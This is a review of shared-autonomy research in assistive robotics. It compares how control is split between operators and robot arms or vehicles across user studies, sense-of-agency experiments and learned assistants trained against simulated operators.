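In this experiment, which part of the work the robot did mattered more than how much of it the robot did. The arm's joints did not match a human arm's, so planning a route was hard for people and fairly easy for a computer. People were already reasonably good at choosing a grasp in a pile of unfamiliar objects.

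### Help that comes too late

The operators in Leeper and colleagues' study pointed to what they wanted, but when the machine has to infer the goal from movement, its help may come too late to be much use. Javdani and colleagues ran two experiments comparing hindsight optimisation, which helps with every likely goal from the start, with blending that begins only once the machine is confident in its prediction.

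In the first, 10 people used a robot arm to grasp objects. They were faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending, but felt less in control. Overall, they slightly preferred blending, though the difference could have been due to chance. As on Dragan and Srinivasa's easy tasks, the faster method was not clearly the favourite.

Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people for the second experiment, with the bites of food. Blending, which gave no help 69% of the time, was not significantly better than direct teleoperation in success rate, completion time or number of mode switches. Participants ranked blending below hindsight optimisation.

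A simple example shows why timing matters. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to line up the fork and 10 more to move it to the food. A machine that becomes confident only after the fork is lined up, and then doubles the speed, saves 5 seconds. A gentler machine that shortens the whole movement by a third saves 10. To match that, the late machine would have to finish the approach instantly and be right every time.

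Lining up the fork also requires more mode switching on a joystick than any other part of the job, because the person has to adjust the fork's angle as well as its position. A blending system that waits to help gives no assistance with this most tedious part, then helps with a nearly straight movement people could have managed themselves.

Lowering the confidence threshold would make help start sooner, but it would also make wrong takeovers more common. Hindsight optimisation avoids this trade-off as long as some movement brings the arm closer to all the likely goals. But it also gives more help in total, so the feeding experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of amount. To do that, an experimenter would have to give the same amount of help early to some people and late to others.

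People's opinion of hindsight optimisation seems to depend on how much they need it. In Song and colleagues' keyboard navigation experiment, people driving without assistance reached the goal on about 95% of trips, and only one participant preferred hindsight optimisation. Others called its help "too present" and "too aggressive", and it often forced them onto a shorter path than the one they wanted. Most preferred the researchers' own system, which does little in open space and helps more when the robot is about to hit something or is close to the predicted goal. Some experts could hardly tell that system from direct control.

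Early help was so valuable in the feeding experiment because a fork on a multi-jointed arm is difficult to line up from the start, whereas a robot driving across open ground needs no help until it gets near an obstacle. Help is most useful when the task is hardest for the person, which happens at different times in different tasks. The repulsive force in the navigation experiment may also have contributed to the complaints.

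### An unreliable machine that people can overrule at once

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nearly full control to a machine that usually fails, and people did much better with it than without it. The 16% rule would have given that machine very little control.

The machine was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The tasks included putting cups on plates in a simulator and, with a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Alone, the machine succeeded 8.3% of the time in both settings. Fourteen able-bodied people then used it with a game controller in the simulator, and 13 of them also used it on the real arm.

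Whenever the person left the controls alone, the machine had full control, so α was 1. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for what should happen when the person moved the stick. Under the first, which this section will call human override, the person got full control at once and α fell to 0. (They call it "takeover", but it is the person who takes over.) Under equal blending, α fell to 0.5. Under the agreement rule, α depended on the angle between the two commands:

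α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 × cos(angle)))

This gives the machine almost all the control when both commands point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and almost none when they are opposed.

| | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Direct teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
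| Human override | 65.5% | 77.4% |

On the real arm, all three rules were significantly better than direct teleoperation. In simulation, only the agreement rule was significantly better, and equal blending gave no improvement. Zhou and colleagues think equal blending didn't help because one simulated task required a long movement directly opposite to the machine's, and blending the two equally cancels them out. In simulation, people also found equal blending about as tiring as direct teleoperation, while the other two rules cut workload ratings by about a third.

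Such an unreliable machine was probably useful for two reasons. A machine can fail at a whole task and still make many good movements along the way, and people needed to intervene less than half the time. They could also stop it quickly. In the 2012 experiment, a wrong takeover lost 48 seconds and a right one saved 9. If the person can cancel a wrong movement after one second and a right one still saves 9, the machine breaks even when it is right one time in ten, or 1/(1 + 9). The 16% limit therefore applies to takeovers that are slow to undo, and a designer may find it easier to speed up cancelling than to improve the predictor.

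The size of the improvement depends partly on the time limits, which were 30 seconds in simulation and 50 on the real arm. People who succeeded by direct teleoperation on the real arm took 42 seconds on average, so others probably ran out of time on tasks they could have finished. Operators of the real arm also watched through a webcam, and their trials ended as soon as an object fell over. Direct teleoperation would have done better with more time and a better view.

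Preferences again varied. On the real arm, six of the 13 people ranked human override first, four equal blending, three the agreement rule, and none direct teleoperation. Zhou and colleagues also tested the system at home with an experienced user who has quadriplegia. The user succeeded at least as often with the system as with direct teleoperation and finished faster, but this result comes from only one person.

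### When sharing brings no benefit

If people can overrule a machine instantly, more elaborate ways of combining their commands with the machine's may add little. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of steering a simulated telepresence robot, a camera on wheels through which a distant person looks around. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and guided the robot along a forest path with pools of toxic waste that the robot could not detect. A one-second delay imitated a slow network.

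In the switching condition, the robot drove itself until the person took over the steering, much like human override in Zhou and colleagues' study. In the shared condition, the robot always drove itself, but the person could ask it to move up to 5 metres to the left or right. The route-planning program then favoured routes across a strip of ground on that side, so the robot moved over if the way was clear.

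Kalliokoski and colleagues had built the shared method to fix a fault in an earlier version, which returned to its own route as soon as the person stopped steering. Users had complained of "fighting against the robot". The new method kept the requested change for longer, and the researchers expected it to be less demanding than switching.

It did not do so to any significant degree in either of two experiments with 20 people each. Kalliokoski and colleagues suspected that people with nothing else to do would give steering their full attention with either method, so participants in the second experiment also had to spot animals along the way. Navigation was about equally efficient with both methods. Experiments this small could easily miss a small advantage but would probably have detected a large one. Both methods leave the robot to drive itself most of the time, which may account for most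 of the benefit.

Shared control can even be the least popular arrangement. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes software that stops a robot arm from moving too close to an obstacle. One group of participants liked having no assistance, and the other liked shared autonomy combined with these safety limits. Shared autonomy without the limits got mixed reviews, and people said they lost control when the help departed from what they wanted. The safety limits alone, with no help towards a goal, led to the fewest collisions.

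An average rating would hide a split like this. If half the participants want no help and half want a lot, the average will point to a moderate amount, which may suit none of them.

Showing people what the machine has predicted could change their opinion of it without any change in α. Dragan and Srinivasa's students had complained that they could not tell whether the aggressive machine was right. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people used an arm for shelving and sorting, with and without various kinds of feedback about the machine's prediction. Only two preferred assistance without feedback for shelving, and only one for sorting. Most wanted a visual display (19 for shelving and 16 for sorting), but they disagreed about how detailed it should be. More than half preferred the richer display for shelving, while nearly half preferred the sparser one for sorting. Few chose direct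 teleoperation, so people objected only to help they could not anticipate.

### How much a small experiment can show

The typical user study in Hagenow and colleagues' survey had 10 participants. Suppose 10 people each try two modes and say which they prefer. By the usual 5% standard, at least nine must agree for the result to count as significant. If 70% of all users really prefer one of the modes, an experiment with 10 people has only a 15% chance of detecting it. With 25 people, the chance rises to about 50%.

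Javdani and colleagues found no significant difference in preferences in the grasping experiment, but with a study this small, there may well be a real one. Small experiments are better at detecting large effects. The loss from a wrong takeover in Dragan and Srinivasa's study was large enough to detect with eight students, but eight are far too few to establish that the break-even point is 16% rather than, say, 10% or 25%.

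Skill can also distort comparisons between small groups. Leeper and colleagues found that people who had played three-dimensional video games grasped 5.6 objects on average, compared with 3.9 for people who had played none. In a group of four or five, like those in You and Hauser's experiment, two keen players could noticeably raise the average. Having everyone try every mode avoids this problem but creates another, because practice in one mode affects how people do in the next. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a study that divides 33 people into three separate groups, giving the difficulty of telling practice from assistance as the reason. One group has no assistance, one has help based on the geometry of the task, and one has help that responds to the operator's emotional state. Each group has only about 11 people.

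Most participants in these experiments were able-bodied, and many were students. Someone who depends on a robot arm every day has more practice, more to lose from a mistake and perhaps less strength to resist the arm when it wrongly takes control. An hour-long experiment also cannot show whether distrust fades or whether people stop checking a machine that is usually right.

Results are difficult to compare across laboratories because, as Hagenow and colleagues point out, the field has no common benchmark. The most widely used measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, and many papers add their own task-specific measures. Researchers usually test their own new method against older ones, and they choose the tasks, the settings and the amount of practice.

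In Zhou and colleagues' own experiment on the real arm, nobody ranked direct teleoperation above all three versions of their system. The system did worse in a later experiment described in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), in which 12 people compared it with direct teleoperation, another assistant called CASPER and a new method. Eleven preferred the new method, and the twelfth preferred direct teleoperation. Eight ranked Zhou and colleagues' system last. Users complained that it "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

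## Studies in which users choose the level of help or report how much control they feel

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the rule for α and tested it on able-bodied people. Other studies have recruited people who need a robot arm, let users adjust the level of help, or measured how much control people felt they had.

### Three weeks with an assistive arm

Kim and colleagues recruited ten people with spinal cord injuries at the neck. Most of them could not pick up any of the six household objects in the test unaided. The objects stood on two shelves, one at worktop height and one near the floor. The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups, each of which practised with one mode for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The manual group steered the gripper with 18 on-screen buttons. The autonomous group clicked on an object in a camera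 picture, and the arm moved to it and grasped it.

At the end, everyone filled in a questionnaire about the arm's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, on a scale from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00. This gap is small compared with the autonomous group's standard deviation of 0.67, and the manual group scored lower on self-esteem. Each group also rated only its own mode, so Jain and Argall overstate the result when they cite the study, in *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, as showing that people prefer manual control for grasping. The autonomous group had much less work to do but was no more satisfied, and that needs explaining.

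One clue is that people in the autonomous group were less satisfied the more clicks they had needed, with a correlation of −0.9. In the manual group the correlation was only −0.3. Kim and colleagues conclude that people forgive their own poor performance more readily than a machine's. Kim and Behal (2009), in *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*, add that the autonomous mode was slower and less convenient than its users had expected. Both explanations are plausible, but in groups this small one unhappy person can produce a strong correlation.

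The manual group also became much faster with practice over the three weeks, while the autonomous group's times hardly changed because the computer did most of the work. Kim and colleagues report that by the end the two modes took about the same time. After only one session, manual control would probably have looked worse. The Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF reports in *Clinical Activities* that the groups' times did not differ significantly on the upper shelf, but the autonomous group was faster on the lower shelf, where the gripper hid the object from view.

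### Letting users reshape the curve

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people adjust the arbitration curve to suit themselves. Four had spinal cord injuries and 13 had no injury. The curve had three parameters:

- the confidence at which help begins
- the confidence at which help reaches its maximum
- the maximum share

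Participants did not set the two confidence thresholds or the machine's maximum share directly. They asked for "more" or "less" help, or "a little more" or "a little less", and an operator changed the settings. "More" raised the maximum by 0.1 and lowered both thresholds by 0.1. If someone asked for more help and then at once for less, the operator halved the step. The curve from Jain and Argall's 2018 study of intent recognition has thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 and a maximum of 0.7. One request for "more" would change these to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and at a confidence of 0.5 the machine's share would rise from 0.23 to 0.40.

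All 17 participants first tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels of help. They then adjusted the curve for two tasks, reaching to grasp a mug or a box and bringing a spoon to a bowl. This took about 10 minutes on average, and everyone found a setting they were satisfied with. Gopinath and colleagues report that every chosen level matched the minimum or maximum preset or lay between them, but they do not give the final parameter values.

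The 17 people each made one choice per task, 34 in all. In 7 of these, the person was slower with the chosen setting than with the maximum preset, by at least one standard error. In 14, they switched joystick modes more often. Because the participants had already tried the maximum, Gopinath and colleagues argue that some willingly gave up performance to keep more control. The questionnaire answers fit this reading only loosely. Participants rated their own contribution to the task at 5.5 out of 7 and the machine's at 5.1, but the questionnaires did not cover why they had chosen their settings.

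The seven slower cases are weak evidence by themselves. Each average comes from three trials, so if the two settings were equally fast, chance would still produce a gap that large in roughly 5 to 8 of the 34 cases. The changes between the first task and the second are more convincing. People without injuries reduced the help for their second task and did worse as a result, while people with injuries increased it, finished faster and switched modes less. Half the participants did the tasks in one order and half in the other, so a difference in task difficulty probably does not explain these changes.

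With the maximum preset, the injured participants were significantly slower than the uninjured participants, but when participants used their own settings, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the groups' performance statistically equivalent, but four injured people are too few to show equivalence. The gap probably narrowed partly because the uninjured participants slowed down.

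### Who decides how to pick up a strawberry

A person and a machine can share control of each movement, or the machine can make all the movements while the person makes some of the decisions. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, used the second approach with a robot arm that feeds people pieces of fruit on a fork.

Ten people with mobility impairments used the robot to eat. In the low-autonomy mode, they chose a piece of fruit and then made three decisions: whether the fork should go in vertically or at a tilt, whether it should reach their mouth horizontally or at a tilt, and when it should approach. In each of three partly autonomous modes, the robot made one of those decisions for them. In some trials, the researchers also made the robot make errors, such as failing to pick up the fruit, and had it recover after one try.

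Ratings of control, effort and willingness to use the robot every day did not differ significantly between the modes. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of the same trials, and their ratings did not differ significantly either. Having the robot make one decision out of three did not noticeably reduce the effort, which may be why people saw little reason to prefer it.

This does not support direct teleoperation, because even the low-autonomy robot planned and carried out every movement. One participant, who had a robotic arm at home with no autonomous functions, said that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes. Trials in the study averaged a minute and a half.

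The six people with more severe limitations rated the modes significantly higher than the other four did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expect more of a robot. One of the six disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, then let the robot "decide everything else", but still wanted to control the speed.

Participants said they would accept an error rate of about 30% when the robot was picking up food and 25% when it was bringing food to the mouth, in return for more autonomy. Both rates are well above the 16% at which Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive mode stopped saving time, but missing a strawberry and spearing it on the next try wastes far less than 48 seconds. Participants were also guessing about a future meal, and people who live with a robot that misses three bites in ten might become less patient.

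Preferences also depended on whether people ate alone. When alone, they rated voice commands above a touchscreen or button, but they rated the touchscreen higher when a caregiver ate and talked with them. One person complained that the voice system interrupted the conversation.

### A dial for the machine's share

Jain and Argall proposed letting users adjust the help during a task with a knob, a slider or buttons. The control could alter the steepness of the curve, its maximum, or α itself. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, built a version in which a dial sets α directly. They also measured the sense of agency, a person's feeling of causing and controlling an action.

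They told the robot which object the person was supposed to grasp, so it never steered toward the wrong one. It affected only the direction of the movement. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, and the push determined the speed.

In the first part of the study, 24 people each made five pairs of grasps on a small can, without the dial and without knowing α. Most could tell which grasp of a pair had more help if the shares differed by 0.2 or more. At a difference of 0.1, most thought the help was equal. After each pair, people rated four statements about control, including one about whether the arm had seemed to obey their will.

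Users felt less in control as α rose, but mostly in the middle of the range. Their ratings did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1, but fell significantly from 0.25 to 0.5 and again from 0.5 to 0.75. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a designer could give the machine a quarter of the control with little loss of the user's sense of agency. Raising the machine's share from three-quarters to all of the control would reduce that sense only a little further.

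Grasps in which users felt more in control also took longer paths, with a correlation of 0.52. Collier and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But raising α both shortens the path and lowers felt control, so path length and felt control would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The trade-off is also not strict, since some grasps with a high α had a nearly ideal path and a control rating above neutral.

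Collier and colleagues suggest that a machine could estimate the loss of agency as it happens from the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement. In the example of the mug and the box, a person pushes 37 degrees to the right while the machine aims straight ahead for the mug. The arm moves about 18 degrees away from the push at α = 0.5, and 9 degrees away at α = 0.25. If the person pushes straight towards the mug, the angle is zero at every α. On this measure, a large machine share reduces agency only when the person and the machine disagree, so better predictions would preserve agency as well as save time. In the study, larger angles went with lower ratings.

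In the second part, people used the dial while grasping a water bottle and, as a harder task, a golf ball on a tee. The dial always started at 0.5. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average α was at or close to 0.5; in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. In two-thirds of trials, the person did not touch the dial after the trial began. Only 16% of trials included a change large enough to notice.

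Collier and colleagues point out that the dial's starting position may have influenced people, and that using the dial while steering may have been too much trouble, so the results may not reflect a preference for sharing control equally. Starting the dial at 0.2 for some participants and at 0.8 for others would separate a real preference from a tendency to leave the dial where it was. Participants had also heard that speed did not matter, which removed one reason to want help. Most of them were under 30, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results to disabled users, whose sense of agency may differ.

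### Does felt control fall steadily?

In some laboratory experiments, help made people feel more in control, the opposite of what Collier and colleagues found. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would turn it away.

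The computer ignored between 32% and 50% of key presses in those trials, depending on the delay. Yet at the two longer delays, students finished sooner and felt more in control with this help than without it. At the 100-millisecond delay, the help changed neither their speed nor their feeling of control. Only one student noticed that the computer was ignoring many commands.

Wen and colleagues explain the result by proposing that people judge whether they are in control from two kinds of evidence. One is how closely the effect of their action matches what they expected. The other is success, since someone who keeps reaching the goal is probably in control. When a long delay makes it hard to connect a key press with its effect, people rely more on success.

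Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which this stops working. In each of two experiments, 30 participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The participants were not told that the computer was helping them by reducing the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. This applies the blending formula to positions instead of velocities, so a 33% reduction means α = 0.33.

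The last column of this table follows from the formula. To move the cursor 1 centimetre away from where the computer would put it, the person must make a movement that would shift an unassisted cursor by 1/(1 − α) centimetres.

| Machine's share α | Felt control, compared with no help | Input needed to shift the cursor 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | higher | 1.5 cm |
| 0.66 | no significant difference | 2.9 cm |
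| 0.80 | no significant difference | 5 cm |
| 0.90 | no significant difference | 10 cm |
| 0.95 | lower | 20 cm |
| 1 | lower | impossible |

People felt more in control with a little help. This feeling then levelled off, and it fell below its starting level only when α exceeded 0.9. However, people rated their own performance highest at full automation. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough for operators to keep their sense of agency, but that the turning point could differ in other tasks.

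*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which people changed an aircraft's course to avoid a collision. At successive levels of automation, the computer took over choosing the new heading, then entering it, and finally confirming it. Berberian and colleagues measured the sense of agency indirectly through intentional binding, which is people's tendency to underestimate the time between an action and its effect when they feel that they caused the effect. Participants' estimates of that interval grew longer with each increase in automation, which implies a weaker sense of agency.

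So no single curve relates α to felt control. All three studies that tested full automation found a lower sense of agency there than with no automation, but their results differ for smaller shares of automation. Whether people knew about the help does not seem to explain the difference. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) in which help increased felt control even when people knew about it.

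A likelier explanation is that the studies differed in how easily people could see the machine's contribution. In Ueda and colleagues' study, the bar moved unpredictably, so participants could easily mistake the machine's corrections to the cursor for their own good steering. In Collier and colleagues' study, participants pushed a joystick one way and watched a large arm move another way. In the flight simulator, the computer took over whole steps, which left the person nothing to take credit for.

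### Feeling in control without having it

The last column of the table shows why felt control is a poor measure of actual control. At α = 0.9, people felt as much in control as they did without help, but their input had a tenth of its normal effect. This did no harm because the computer was always following the right target, but if it had followed the wrong one, they would have needed very large movements to correct it. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment felt more in control while the computer discarded up to half of their commands, yet they would have struggled to steer to a different square. None of these experiments tested what happens when the machine's prediction is wrong.

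Ratings of control can rise even when the person has no influence. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials the circle stopped by itself whatever they did, and participants knew that such trials existed. They felt more responsible for stopping the circle if it flashed white when they pressed the key, even though the key press had caused only the flash. A manufacturer could use the same trick to raise an assistant's control ratings without giving users more control.

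The outcome of an action also affects how much control people report. In an experiment described in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The trial counted as a success only if the target happened to be white when the dot arrived. People reported more control after successes, even though they had done almost the same thing in the failures. Someone who rates their control of a robot arm just after it drops a cup may therefore underrate the control they had while reaching for the cup.

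### Help triggered by frustration

*Affective Shared Autonomy* compared no help, help triggered by fixed rules and help triggered by the operator's emotional state. The analysis covered ten people in each group. Participants used two robot arms to put blocks in a cup, test tubes in a rack and a block into a tube. For the emotional trigger, a program estimated the operator's state from video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. If it detected frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness continuously for one second, one arm made the next approach by itself, without blending in the person's commands, while the person kept control of the other.

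| | No help | Help triggered by fixed rules | Help triggered by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall control, out of 10 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Mental workload in the first task, out of 10 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of self-reported states that were negative | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Average time for the test tubes | 155 s | 134 s | 140 s |

Both groups with help felt more in control than the group without it, even though an arm sometimes moved by itself. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that people infer control from success. But the paper includes no significance tests for these differences, and with ten people in each group, they could easily reflect who happened to be in it.

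It is even less clear that emotional timing helped. The program's estimate matched the operator's own description of their state only 26% of the time. To trigger help, the program only had to distinguish negative states from all others. It may have done this more accurately, but the paper gives no figure. The group with emotional timing also reported slightly more negative states than the group with fixed rules and was slightly less satisfied overall.

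The workload figures matter more for deciding who should set α. In the first task, both kinds of help made the work feel harder. Participants concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they missed the on-screen notices that help was about to start, and they sometimes struggled against the arm. If asked to choose a level of help at that stage, they might well have chosen none.

### Should users set the level from the start?

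Gopinath and colleagues argue that users should set the level of help because nobody else knows what they are trying to achieve. Comfort and independence are harder to measure than task times and mode switches. In the break-even rule, c is what a person loses when the machine decides for them. Engineers can't measure c directly, but the setting a user chooses gives some indication of it. If someone has tried two settings and picks the one that gives them more control but takes 3 seconds longer per reach, the extra control is apparently worth at least 3 seconds per reach to them.

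That inference assumes the person knows about the 3 seconds. After ten minutes with a robot arm, few people could say how much time each setting saves, and even fewer whether the machine guesses wrong once in 20 reaches or once in four. First choices may therefore reflect the dial's starting position, the novelty of the arm or a single memorable mistake. Kim and colleagues' manual group was still getting faster in its third week, so help would have saved less and less time.

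However, practice does not consistently move people toward more help or toward less. In Gopinath and colleagues' study, injured and uninjured participants moved in opposite directions between their first and second tasks. Finding out how stable such choices are would require asking the same people to choose again after weeks of use, which none of these studies did.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because users are the best judges of how much they mind losing control, even on the first day, but at first are poor judges of how well the machine performs. Measurements from other users can supply that information. A sensible arrangement would start each person at a level of help that has worked for people with similar abilities, let them reduce it at any time, and let them choose again after a few weeks, with figures for the time and errors at each setting. The choice would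 need to stay open after that because, as Gopinath and colleagues note, a person may need more help as a degenerative disease progresses, or less after successful rehabilitation.

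## Assistants trained by machine learning, often against simulated operators

Most of the assistants described so far estimate which goal on a list the person wants and set α from their confidence in that estimate. A designer without a list can let the machine learn by trial and error which actions tend to turn out well, given its sensor readings and the person's command. Such an assistant may never identify a goal, so something other than confidence in a goal has to limit how far it departs from the command.

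### A tolerance in place of a share

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained an assistant for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags. The player can steer left, steer right or do neither, with the main engine on or off, which makes six possible actions. The assistant receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the location of the flags. It also receives the player's key presses and must learn to infer the landing site from them. It loses points for speed, tilt and crashes, and gains points for landing in the right place.

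Over many games, a neural network learns to estimate the value of each action, which is the number of points the program can expect from then on if it takes that action. Always taking the action with the highest value would make the keys seem dead, and people steer badly when they cannot see the effect of what they do. The program therefore discards poor actions and executes whichever of the rest is most like the player's. It keeps an action if

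value ≥ (1 − tolerance) × best value

where all values count upwards from that of the worst action.

Suppose the craft is falling fast and drifting left, and the player presses left with the engine off. The values might be:

| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Right, engine on | 10 |
| No steering, engine on | 8 |
| Left, engine on | 6 |
| Right, engine off | 3 |
| No steering, engine off | 1 |
| Left, engine off | 0 |

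With a tolerance of 0, only the best action remains, so the machine has full control. With a tolerance of 0.5, the three actions that fire the engine remain, and the machine chooses left with the engine on because that keeps the player's steering. With a tolerance of 1, every action remains, so the craft does what the player pressed.

Tolerance thus works like α in reverse, with 0 corresponding to a takeover. (Reddy and colleagues also call it α.) Between the extremes, it differs from a share of control because even a strict program leaves good commands alone and a lenient one still rejects the worst. The program also never averages two commands, so it avoids the problem of Trautman's pillar.

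Reddy and colleagues first tested the assistant on simulated players. A slow player repeated its last action 85% of the time, and a careless player took a random action 30% of the time. A pointing player steered towards the flags but never fired the main engine. With help, the slow player's success rate rose from 15% to 29%, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. The best tolerance was about 0.5 for the slow and careless players but 0 for the pointing player, whose key presses showed where to go but were useless as commands.

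The researchers made the craft's legs tougher because the original game was too hard for people. Twelve people then played 30 games with help and 30 without. The tolerance was 0.6 while they pressed a key and 0 when they did not. All 12 landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help, but players found that the assistant steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

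*AvE* (2020) describes another way to help without knowing the goal, which is to reward the assistant for keeping the craft controllable. A stable craft, unlike a tumbling one, can still go wherever the player decides. This raised the success rate of simulated players in the same game.

Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use random noise to control how much the machine changes a person's command. The assistant adds noise to the command, then cleans up the result with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from examples of skilled control. This makes the command more like a skilled operator's. Adding more noise allows a larger change, until nothing of the person's command remains and the machine determines the action. If skilled commands form a single bell curve, the result is on average a blend that follows the formula Trautman derived, with α rising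 as noise increases. If skilled operators pass a pillar on either side, the result should fall near one of the two routes instead of between them, though heavy noise can move the command to the side the person did not choose.

### Practising on an imitation of the operator

A diffusion assistant needs a supply of skilled examples. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, object that once a machine can do a task expertly by itself, teleoperation is often no longer the bottleneck. Their own system, Residual Copilot, learns only to correct:

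executed command = operator input + correction

The operator's input keeps its full weight, and there is no α. Training rewards the program for completing the task and penalizes it for making large corrections, tilting the gripper, or pressing too hard.

This training takes far more attempts than a person would tolerate, so the program practises in simulation with an imitation of the operator. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) trained a similar assistant for simulated spacecraft and drones, using neural networks to imitate people. Sha and colleagues argue that a network trained on only a few minutes of recordings becomes unreliable once the corrections move the arm into positions the recordings do not cover.

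A lookup program replaces the network. It searches less than five minutes of recorded teleoperation for the moments when the gripper's position, angle and opening were most like the present ones. It picks one of these moments at random, favouring the closest matches, and replays the 5 to 15 commands that followed, which is at most one second of movement at the real arm's rate of 15 commands per second. The program also adds random errors to expose the assistant to a wider range of mistakes.

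They compared assistants trained against each kind of imitation on a simulated task, threading a nut onto a bolt. The scores run from 0 for no meaningful progress to 1 for completion, and each comes from 1,000 trials:

| Simulated operator | No help | Assistant trained against the lookup | Assistant trained against a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup from recordings | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Network trained on recordings | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
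| Near-expert | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Near-expert with delays | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Near-expert with random errors | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The two assistants were trained in the same way except for the operators they practised on, yet one helped every operator and the other made even the near-expert fail. A diffusion assistant guided by the operator's command also did poorly. Its network scored 0.61 alone but at most 0.34 with any of the simulated operators.

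Residual Copilot did not always help either. When inserting a peg, the near-expert scored 0.99 without it and 0.93 with it.

Sha and colleagues then tested it on 16 people using a real arm. Twelve novices meshed gears or inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. The parts fitted with less than a millimetre to spare. Each person did one task, with 5 to 10 trials per method. People succeeded more often with help and generally finished faster, and they reported less workload. In nut threading the success rate rose by up to 30%. (The project page shows a rise from 40% to 100%, but this appears to be one operator, who would have succeeded in two trials out of five without help and all five with it.)

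All 16 participants were male students aged 20 to 30. They knew when they had help, which may have affected their ratings. The experienced operators did not try peg insertion, so the study could not test the simulation's prediction that help would slightly hinder someone already good at that task.

### Correcting a machine that can work alone

Zhou and colleagues' SAPS combines a person's commands with those of an already trained vision-language-action model and needs no training against a real or simulated operator. The rules for α described earlier govern only the arm's movement. After the person opens or closes the gripper, the machine cannot immediately reverse that action. In simulation it must first try to do so twice, and on the real arm it must wait five seconds.

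In further tests, Zhou and colleagues had expert users correct the model when objects were out of their usual places. When an object was at least 15 centimetres from its position in training, the model succeeded 22.9% of the time alone and more than 93% of the time with a person's corrections. Evidently the model could still grasp the object but needed someone to steer it there.

Despite his faster times with sharing, the user with quadriplegia who tried the system at home ranked direct teleoperation first, both in simulation and on the real arm. On the real arm, he rated the workload of direct teleoperation at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 37 to 44 for the three kinds of sharing. In simulation, two of the three reduced his workload, but he still preferred direct teleoperation. Zhou and colleagues think this may be because he was very experienced at controlling robots and had no training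 with SAPS.

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use blending for a different purpose, to teach a robot to work alone. In the usual method, a person watches the robot, takes full control when it makes a mistake, and the robot then retrains on the corrections. Smith and colleagues blend the person's correction with the robot's own action:

α = f(agreement) × f(confidence)

f(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (w − push − 0.5)))

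Agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two commands, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Confidence is high when the robot's current observations resemble its training data. Push is the size of the person's input, from 0 to 1.

If the commands agree perfectly and confidence is 0.9, a gentle push of 0.2 gives an α of 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84, while a firmer push of 0.6 gives only 0.27 × 0.12 = 0.03. If the commands are at right angles, α is almost zero even with the gentle push. The system calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and averages each new value with the previous one so that control does not shift abruptly.

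Smith and colleagues compared several versions of the formula on a simulated coffee-making task to see which parts matter. The second column shows how often the robot succeeded alone after three rounds of corrections. The third column shows the median time before the arm's movement came within 20% of what the person was commanding.

| Control during corrections | Robot's later success alone | Time to regain control |
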